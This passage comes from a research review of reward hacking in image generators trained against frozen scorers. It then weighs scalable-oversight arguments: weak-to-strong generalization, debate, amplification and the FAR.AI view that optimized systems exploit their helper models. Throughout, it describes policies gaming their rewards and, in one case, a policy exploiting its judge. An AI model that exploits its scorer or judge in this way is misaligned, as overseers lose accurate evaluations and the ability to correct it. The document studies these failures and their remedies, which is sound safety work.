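In one stress test that rewarded dark pictures, DNO produced almost completely black ones and lost the white cat in the prompt, while MIRA's pictures stayed closer to the prompt. In a test with the aesthetic score, MIRA's pictures also stayed closer to ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5 output, with a CMMD distance of 0.063 compared with 0.281 for DNO. CMMD is better evidence than the paper's other measure of drift, because that measure is the same estimate that MIRA penalises.

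In one study, 100 participants preferred MIRA's pictures to DNO's in 80% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On the larger SDXL, with a different reward and different prompts, the figure was 56%. Best-of-n selection did almost as well as MIRA when both had equal computing time and used the aesthetic score as the reward. GPT-4o chose MIRA's picture over the best of 50 in 53% of those comparisons.

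Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, report that a better constraint on the noise prevents reward hacking in a one-step image generator. Some earlier constraints checked little more than the overall size of the noise, which can be right even when the noise contains a visible pattern. Their constraint checks both the distribution of the noise values and their frequency spectrum, where such patterns show up.

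The two results are compatible because Zhai and colleagues' proof concerns the distance from one particular noise sample, while Hwang and colleagues test whether the noise could plausibly be a random draw. Plausible noise should lead to a picture that the generator could have produced anyway, however far that noise is from the starting sample. But the tests are fixed formulas, so an extensive search might find noise that passes them and still produces a strange picture.

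Either restraint can limit adversarial exploitation by keeping images close to what the generator normally produces, but this also preserves the generator's usual faults.

### Combining scorers

If the reward is the lowest of several scores, an exploit has to get a high score from every scorer. When three scorers each wrongly accept 10% of bad outputs, all three accept the same bad output only 0.1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if their errors are identical.

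Coste and colleagues found in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that cautiously combining the scores of several reward models reduces over-optimization in language models. Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members share errors, especially when they share pretraining. This is a concern for image generation, since HPS, PickScore and the LAION aesthetic predictor are all based on CLIP.

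Image researchers more often add the scores together, which lets the policy improve whichever score is easiest to raise. When Mao and colleagues trained on PickScore plus a text reader, text accuracy rose to 0.91, but PickScore ended at 21.60, slightly below the starting model's score.

Ba and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on four equally weighted scorers. The trained model's pictures beat the starting model's 83% of the time on HPS, but only 47% to 52% of the time on each of the other three scores. Only 27% of the pictures improved on both of the two most accurate scores. Chance alone would give 25% if the two scores were independent, so the mixture did almost nothing to improve them jointly.

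One remedy sets separate targets for each prompt. The generator first draws 50 pictures, and a picture's scores become targets if no other picture scores at least as high from every scorer. During training, GPT-4o inspects samples for early signs of damage. When it finds any, the system drops the scorer responsible and returns to an earlier version of the generator. The two scorers left at the end were the most accurate.

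With this method, 48% of pictures improved on both remaining scores. Much of the benefit seems to come from dropping scorers. When Ba and colleagues added the GPT-4o check to a version with fixed targets, the share of pictures that improved on all four scores, including those from the dropped scorers, rose from 7% to 15%.

Ten annotators preferred the full method's pictures in 80% of comparisons with pictures from training on a weighted mixture of scorers, but in only 61% of comparisons with pictures from training on the most accurate scorer alone. This suggests that one accurate scorer can be better than a mixture that includes weak ones.

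Developers can also add rewards aimed at particular exploits. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models encourage garbled text that nobody requested, so at least something similar to the lettering exploit still occurs. A check on each picture can catch this. A drift toward photorealism is harder to recognise from one picture, so the paper compares the policy's picture with one that the frozen starting model draws for the same prompt. Unlike a KL penalty, this comparison discourages only one kind of change. Targeted rewards work only for exploits that someone has already noticed.

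Combining scorers can address all three failures, but only where the scorers' weaknesses differ. A second scorer can cover an inherited blind spot if it detects the fault that the first misses, and it can raise a capability ceiling if it distinguishes outputs that the first scores equally. HPS and the detector both recognised malformed objects poorly, so Hong and colleagues reduced that problem little by combining them.

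### Retraining the scorer

In their survey, Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking in image generators partly to the policy being constantly updated while the scorer stays fixed. Retraining the scorer on the policy's current outputs removes that mismatch and counters scorer drift.

Mao and colleagues tried this with PickScore. They had noticed that it gave low scores to many high-quality pictures, so they collected reference pictures from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator. Whenever the policy's average score rose above the references' average, they retrained the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to minimise

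−log R(reference) − log( 1 − R(generated) )

where R is the scorer's output. This loss pushes the scores of reference pictures up and those of the policy's pictures down, so an exploit that had earned a high score soon stops working.

The resulting policy reached a PickScore of 22.78, almost the same as Flow-GRPO's 22.82, and human evaluators preferred its image quality in 70% of comparisons. But the Flow-GRPO run evidently had no KL penalty, so the result doesn't show that retraining beats a well-tuned penalty. The new policy still had somewhat lower image quality than the starting model, which Mao and colleagues attribute to bias remaining in PickScore.

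Replacing PickScore with the vision model DINOv2 produced more consistent gains. DINOv2 stayed frozen, and only a small classifier on top of it was trained to separate reference pictures from generated ones. People preferred the resulting images to the starting model's on aesthetics in 72% of comparisons. Text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.69 and the GenEval score from 0.61 to 0.69, although the classifier did not directly check spelling or object counts.

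People also preferred these pictures to those from a policy rewarded for plain DINO similarity (75% on aesthetics, 66% on quality). This is the closest the experiments come to comparing a fixed scorer with a retrained one, but the form of the reward also changed.

In principle, retraining can address all three failures, because the scorer receives new information. If Qwen-Image draws hands correctly and the policy doesn't, the scorer can learn to penalise extra fingers. But it can also learn to penalise harmless differences from Qwen-Image's style, and the training doesn't teach it to penalise faults that both generators share. If its encoder is frozen, it can't learn distinctions that the encoder has lost. The method also needs a source of better pictures, which the developer of the strongest generator may not have.

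Fresh human labels would avoid that last problem but require more human work. Gao and colleagues' text scorers needed roughly 2,000 comparisons to clearly beat chance. If an image scorer needed that many new comparisons at each of ten updates, people would have to make 20,000, which would take about 56 hours at ten seconds each. A large developer could afford that, but subtle faults take longer to judge and a long run may need more updates.

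Remedies can also make training unstable. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) describes training a policy that generates chords together with a discriminator that estimates how realistic the chords are. The discriminator penalised unrealistic shortcuts, but updating it jointly with the policy made learning less stable.

The policy can also distort its own supervision. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* demonstrates this with written critiques instead of scores. When the generator produces a failed picture, a frozen critic writes a more detailed prompt. A copy of the generator, called the teacher, receives this prompt, and the generator learns to imitate the teacher's response from the original prompt alone. The researchers told the critic to add sunset light to every scene.

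Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium initially drew sunsets in about 2% of its pictures. In one version of the method, the share passed 80% by the fifth round when the teacher stayed fixed. When the latest generator became the new teacher each round, the share reached 98% within two rounds, because each new teacher had already been trained to draw sunsets more often.

Updating the teacher was harmful only because the training signal contained the bias. The paper's solution is to compare two versions of the critic's prompt that differ only in the disputed detail, such as "four" or "three" monkeys, so that the bias toward sunsets cancels out. With that change, sunsets stayed at about 2% even with an updated teacher, and the Soft-TIFA score rose from 19.6 to 30.2.

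### Held-out scorers

Most of these trials check for reward hacking with a *held-out scorer*, a model that supplied no reward during training. If the training score rises while the held-out score falls, the policy has probably exploited the training scorer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues proposed this comparison as a quantitative measure of over-optimization. It costs much less than collecting human ratings, and a developer can repeat it throughout a training run.

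Checking results with a second scorer is a weak test when it resembles the scorer used for training. Deng and colleagues trained on one CLIP-based scorer, the aesthetic predictor, and checked the results with two others, HPSv2 and PickScore. Their check worked because the aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt and the other two don't. It would be less likely to reveal an error that comes from CLIP's image encoder, since all three scorers could share that error.

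Held-out scoring clearly failed in Liu and colleagues' PickScore run. Without the penalty, all four held-out models gave the generator higher ratings than the starting model, even though the generator had lost its variety. Liu and colleagues suspect that PickScore overlaps with these models. A more basic problem is that each model rates one picture at a time, so even perfect ratings would not reveal that the pictures were all alike.

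Held-out scorers also need questions that cover the relevant flaw. Soft-TIFA's questions cover only what the prompt requested, so it doesn't directly penalise unwanted sunsets. The researchers measured these by asking InternVL3.5-38B specifically about sunsets, which they could do because they had deliberately introduced the tendency to add them.

A held-out scorer gradually loses its independence if developers use it to make choices. Suppose a team tries ten settings, saves 20 versions of the policy from each run, and publishes the version with the best held-out score. This is best-of-n selection from 200 candidates, and it favours versions that the held-out scorer happens to overrate. The final comparison needs a different scorer, or human raters, not used in the selection.

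## What the evidence means for arguments about supervising stronger AI

Most of these remedies rely on people being able to tell a good output from a bad one, even if only to check the held-out scorers. Scalable oversight research is about what to do when people no longer can, for example because a model has written a million lines of complicated code. Four arguments from that research lead to different predictions about a judge weaker than the system it judges. Frozen scorers provide a partial test of each argument, because people can still look at the pictures and see what the training did.

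### Judging is easier than producing

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues at DeepMind proposed training a reward model on a user's feedback and then training an agent on the reward model's scores. They assume that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If so, people can train agents to do things they couldn't do themselves. They also see an advantage in being able to use a more capable agent in the same setup. Someone who trains a new image generator on an old scorer does roughly this.

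The assumption fails for tasks with few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. A person who can't work out whether 2,021 is a prime number can't tell whether the answer "no" is correct either. Leike and colleagues think the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, which in this example could be "43 times 47" and is easy to check.

This exception covers some perception tasks but not others. It takes less skill to recognise a dolphin on a bicycle than to paint one, so the scorer for an image generator starts with an advantage. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, for example, learned to put cups to the left of umbrellas from the scores of a detector that can't generate images. But if the policy's task is to count the turtles in a photograph, the judge has to count them too, and a weaker judge will count them less well. Asking for an explanation could help here as well.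 The policy could draw a box around each turtle, and the judge would only have to check the boxes and look for turtles without one.

A scorer can have an easier task than the model it scores and still do it badly. Most of these scorers were built to recognise things, and a good recogniser ignores defects that a scorer should notice. Text readers, for example, overlook damaged letters. The model behind TextPecker could find such damage after Zhu and colleagues trained it to, so it had been capable of the task but untrained for it.

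Optimization also makes the scorer's task harder. A generator succeeds if it produces one good picture, but a scorer used as a reward must avoid overrating any kind of bad picture that the generator could learn to produce. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that learned models are vulnerable to adversarial inputs and do poorly on unfamiliar data, but they don't think this contradicts their assumption that a model can learn a user's intentions.

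Defenders of the argument can reply that a frozen scorer differs from the 2018 plan, in which the user keeps giving feedback while the agent trains and the reward model keeps learning from it. A user who saw "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles would mark the picture down, and the trick would soon stop raising the score. This is a fair reply, but it means the plan depends on how quickly people notice and correct errors as well as on how easy judging is.

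### A strong model can outgrow weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that a weak supervisor only has to draw out what a strong model already knows. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably already represents whether the code does what the user asked.

They tested this with a small model in place of the human supervisor. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. Another copy of the larger model, trained on correct labels, set the ceiling. They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

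PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The performance gap recovered is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor, and 1 if the student does as well as it would have with correct labels.

One experiment used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise two DINO vision models from 2021, which had learned from images without labels. AlexNet classified 56.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Burns and colleagues kept the DINO models frozen and trained a simple classifier on top of each, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs.

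| Student | With AlexNet's labels | With correct labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| DINO, ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both students outperformed their supervisor, but the stronger one fell further short of its potential. AlexNet, the "weak" supervisor, has about 60 million parameters, more than twice as many as the ResNet-50 student.

The main experiments used language models. On 22 classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. Adding a loss term that reinforced the student's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% of the gap when the supervisor was only slightly weaker, but almost nothing with the weakest supervisors.

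Reward modelling, the task closest to building a scorer, gave the worst results. Students learned from weak labels which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, and usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Extra training on the text of the answers, without preference labels, raised that by 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues measured only the accuracy of these reward models and left training a policy on them to future work.

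How much a student improves on its labels depends on the kind of errors in them. Burns and colleagues compared two sets of weak labels with the same accuracy. The student became much more accurate than its labels when the errors were random, but it hardly improved on a supervisor that used a subset of the student's own features and whose errors it could easily copy.

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) presents a theory in which the student's gain over its supervisor roughly equals the disagreement that remains between them after training. If the weak labels have an average squared error of 0.30, and the student's predictions differ from the labels by 0.10 on the same measure, the student's error should be about 0.20. This applies to a student that has fitted the labels as closely as its own representation allows, so disagreement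 by itself doesn't show that a student has improved.

Some weak labels do more harm than good. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on labels from GPT-2. The student recovered 46% of the gap on science questions but only 4% on yes-or-no questions about a text. On the yes-or-no questions, adding the extra confidence term from 2023 left the student less accurate than its supervisor (62.2% against 64.9%). Lang and colleagues then trained the student to predict whether it knew an answer, and replaced GPT-2's label with the student's own when it probably did. This raised the share of the gap recovered to 65% on the science questions and 15% on the yes-or-no questions. The method still needs some trustworthy labels, because the student learned to predict what it knew from other datasets with correct answers.

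In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained student reward models of 8 billion parameters on preference labels from supervisors of 1 and 1.7 billion, then tested them on preference datasets that neither had been trained on. With plain fine-tuning, the student beat its supervisor in 22 of 24 tests. Its average lead was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points on the dataset it had trained on, because the supervisor also did worse on unfamiliar data. The researchers describe the gains as fragile, but these results support a milder conclusion.

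The students fell 6.4 points short of the ceiling on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 1.0 on familiar ones. Le and colleagues attribute only just over one point of the 6.4 to the weak labels, so most of the shortfall would remain even if people had labelled all the training data correctly. Unfamiliar outputs therefore look like a bigger problem than a weak teacher for anyone using such a model as a reward.

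A penalty that keeps the student's internal representations close to those of the original model helped in most settings. In one transfer it raised the student's lead over its supervisor from 1.5 to 8.2 points, though in another the student stayed 2.6 points behind. These tests, too, measured accuracy on stored pairs of answers. The only optimization against the reward model was a small trial that used it to pick the best of four answers.

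### Fixed labels and live queries

In a weak-to-strong experiment, researchers choose the examples before training, and the weak model labels each one once. In a reward loop, the policy's own outputs become the examples, so training changes what the scorer has to judge. In symbols, the student minimises an average over a fixed list of N inputs, where w is the weak model:

L = (1/N) · Σ loss( student(xᵢ), w(xᵢ) )

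The weak model's errors have a constant weight in this average. But a policy maximises its average score over outputs it produces itself, so the errors gain weight if they favour something the policy can learn to produce.

Suppose a scorer overrates every picture with lettering, and 1% of pictures have some. If it labels a fixed set of 10,000 pictures, 100 labels are wrong, and that number stays the same throughout training. If the scorer is used in a reward loop instead, and each round multiplies the odds of lettering by 1.5, those odds rise from 1 to 99 to about 34 to 1 after 20 rounds, and 97% of the pictures have lettering.

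Random errors can average out both in training on fixed labels and in a reward loop. Systematic errors are harmful in both. With fixed labels, the usual worst case is a student that copies its supervisor perfectly and recovers none of the gap, whereas a reward loop can leave the policy far worse than it started, as happened with one of Egashira and colleagues' faulty checkers.

Rahman and colleagues tested a fixed and a live reward signal on the same families of language model. For the fixed signal, they replaced correct answers with the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong. The live signal came from the policy's current outputs. Rewarding the policy for confidence made its performance collapse in every setting. When it was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, only models specialised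 in mathematics improved. A general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on science questions at first, but collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single answer.

Unlike a frozen scorer, these live rewards change with the policy, but the comparison still shows how much it matters whether a model can influence its own supervision. Rahman and colleagues also found evidence that supervision draws out what a model already knows. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model failed to learn when 70% of its labels were wrong, but it learned from such labels after extra training on mathematical text and worked solutions.

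Live queries to a weaker model don't always end badly. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, used two frozen versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one from before reinforcement learning on mathematics and one from after it. The reward for each token is

r = log( p_after / p_before )

where the two terms are the probabilities that the versions give to the token. If reinforcement learning tripled a token's probability, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1.

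The small model solved 51.3% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. A 7-billion-parameter student that already solved 56.7% rose to 63.1% when trained on this reward, whereas training it to imitate the small model lowered its score to about 50%. A 4-billion-parameter student rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. The direction of the small model's improvement was useful for training these students, even though its own answers were a poor guide.

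The method has the expected weaknesses of a frozen scorer. The ratio is mostly noise when the student writes text to which both versions assign low probability. Higher reward sometimes accompanied lower accuracy, and the best KL penalty strength differed from pair to pair. Training on 2,000-token responses gave better results than training on 6,000-token ones, possibly because the small models score the later parts of long answers poorly. Live queries worked here in short runs that stayed close to familiar text.

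Park, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, limit the weak model's influence further. An exact check of the answer determines the student's update g, and the weak model can only stretch it along one direction d, the direction in which the weak model itself changed during training:

g′ = g + λ · (d · g) · d

If the exact check gives no update, the weak model contributes nothing, so it can't become a separate training target. Students with 8 billion parameters reached the level of their 4-billion-parameter teachers with 33% to 67% fewer updates than GRPO needed and then passed them, while students trained to match the teachers levelled off. But the method requires an exact check, and developers use frozen perception models mainly where no such check exists.

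Defenders of weak-to-strong generalization can also propose applying it to the scorer. Burns and colleagues hope that weak supervisors could one day train superhuman reward models, which would then train the policy. During training, the policy would query a strong model instead of a weak one. So far this is the least encouraging case, since reward modelling had the lowest recovery in 2023 and the 2026 test still involved no reinforcement learning.

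### Optimization finds the errors of helper models

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay by Gleave and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, is much more pessimistic. Most plans for aligning a powerful AI system use helper models to train or check it. The essay argues that all current machine learning systems have exploitable errors, and that these plans will fail if the main system exploits the errors in its helpers.

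The risk depends on whether the main system can exploit a helper and how strong its incentive is to do so. The essay rates the incentive as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward, because the system is trained to raise its score. It rates the incentive as low for imitation learning, where the main system only has to match a fixed set of demonstrations, and the overall risk there as low to medium. This is close to the distinction between fixed labels and live queries. A tool that developers use only for a final check is also less exposed, although some pressure returns if they use its results to choose settings or stop runs.

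The strongest evidence comes from the board game Go. The FAR.AI team trained an adversary that won 97% of its games against KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. KataGo should be hard to exploit because it was trained to resist opponents. Image classifiers are more vulnerable. A leading defence from 2022 guaranteed 54.6% accuracy on ImageNet against changes too small for people to see, while the best undefended classifier scored 91.0% on unaltered images.

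The image and text cases strongly support the part about incentives. Generators and captioners found errors in their scorers without understanding what a scorer is. The essay allows for this, since its adversary may be "a relatively stupid optimization process". The cases give less support to the idea that more capable systems are more dangerous to a fixed helper, because experiments that varied policy size gave conflicting results. The Go result also doesn't depend on a stronger attacker, since the adversary was no better at Go in general. So a scorer isn't safe just because it is larger than its policy, which fits the lettering exploit, where the scorer was several times larger than the generator.

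"Fail" is also too strong a word for many of the results. Hong and colleagues' smaller image model improved overall on every reward they tried, although it still produced malformed objects.

Gleave and colleagues could answer that these policies were weak, and that a far more capable one wouldn't have to find an error by chance. An exploit that a small model produces once in a million outputs might be obvious to a system that understood its scorer. No experiment with frozen perception models tests this. The essay gives a 20% chance that researchers will solve the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they will solve it afterwards and a 35% chance that they never will. It therefore favours alignment methods that still work when the helpers have exploitable errors.

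### The overseer has to grow with the system

If a fixed judge eventually fails, an alternative could be to improve the judge along with the system. Leike and colleagues proposed *recursive reward modelling*, in which an agent trained in one round helps the user evaluate the next, more capable agent. For example, someone judging a long report could have one assistant check the figures and another check the references.

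Also in 2018, Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei described *iterated amplification* in *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts*. An overseer splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer them, and the overseer combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, so its copies are more useful in the next round. On five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, training this way was only modestly slower than training on correct answers. Simple programs replaced the human overseer, so the experiment didn't test whether people can split up real questions well.

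In *debate*, two copies of a strong model argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge decides. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) tested this method. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser assigned to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. Debate also beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Results were mixed on tasks without this difference, such as mathematics and logic. Stronger debaters made the judges somewhat more accurate. The study didn't train any models by debate, but Kenton's 2026 paper, in which a mathematics policy began to exploit its judge, reports that debate training reduces reward hacking.

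The perception cases offer some support for helping the judge. In Elfatairy and colleagues' test, a frozen vision-language model's judgments matched people's much more often when it judged each part of a prompt separately. Larger scorers also helped. ByteDance's larger scorers produced better image generators in training, and only the largest CLIP model worked as a reward for training the humanoid to kneel. GenEval shows the risk of keeping the same judge while generators improve, since its detector underrated the best new generators most.

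An assistant helps only if it detects what the judge misses. Language models' mistakes have become more alike as the models have become more capable, and a model that checks its own pictures may repeat the error it made in drawing them. The FAR.AI essay rates debate and recursive reward modelling as no safer than ordinary training on a learned reward, because neither helps with outputs that mislead both the person and the assistant. It considers imitation-based amplification less risky, since the model has an incentive to avoid asking its copies questions they would get wrong. But an error in one answer could still spread to all the answers that depend on it.

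Supporters of debate can reply that a debater gains by pointing out its opponent's mistake, even if both debaters come from the same model. This is an advantage over a second scorer that only returns a number, but it doesn't help with a fault that neither debater can detect.

Training a chain of gradually larger models, each supervised by the one before it, has had mixed results. When Burns and colleagues tried this on chess puzzles, the final student recovered more of the performance gap than when it learned directly from the smallest model. The procedure helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all with reward models.

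Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to predict when such chains work in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, published in 2025. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system, and measured how each side's skill depends on general capability. Both use Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which a player rated Δ points below an opponent should score

1 / ( 1 + 10^(Δ/400) )

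Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below its opponent has an expected score of 1/11, or about 9%. Engels and colleagues calculated how often a chain of overseers would succeed across the same gap in general capability, assuming the best number of steps. The success rate was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors planted in code and 9.4% for a war game. All four rates were lower at larger gaps. These are rough estimates from a model fitted to simplified games, but they suggest that the type of oversight task matters a great deal and that a chain of overseers guarantees little by itself.

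### Where the analogy breaks down

A frozen perception model is a much more limited overseer than a person or a current language-model judge. It differs from them in at least four ways that bear on these arguments:

- It can't ask questions. Someone unsure whether a picture shows fourteen coins or seventeen can ask for a view from above. CLIP returns the same number however often a developer runs it.
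- It can't use tools. A person can measure a distance or look up a character in a dictionary, and a model judge can run code or enlarge part of a picture.
- It can't take more time over a hard case. A detector spends about as much computation on a crowded street as on a single cup.
- It can't learn from a mistake. People who have seen one picture with the answer written across it will look for the next, and a developer can warn a model judge about the trick in its instructions.

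These differences make the frozen cases look worse than real oversight would, but probably by less than the list suggests. More time didn't reliably help in Raychev and colleagues' experiments, where judges that reasoned in writing were more accurate than the others but mostly trained worse writers. Using tools and asking questions also takes time, and a training run may need millions of scores, which is why OpenAI trained InstructGPT on scores from a reward model instead of directly from its contractors. The contractors could learn, but between updates the reward model was as frozen as any CLIP model. According to the FAR.AI essay, a policy may exploit such a model faster than people can correct it.

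Other differences make the frozen cases look better than real oversight would. People could see that the turtles were wrong, so researchers knew when to stop a run and which scorer to replace. That independent check is missing when nobody can judge the work. Human errors may also be easier for a model to learn than CLIP's. Burns and colleagues note that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from human writing. Their own student models had no comparable training in predicting a weaker model's mistakes. An image generator has no such training on CLIP either, so it can learn CLIP's errors only by training against it.
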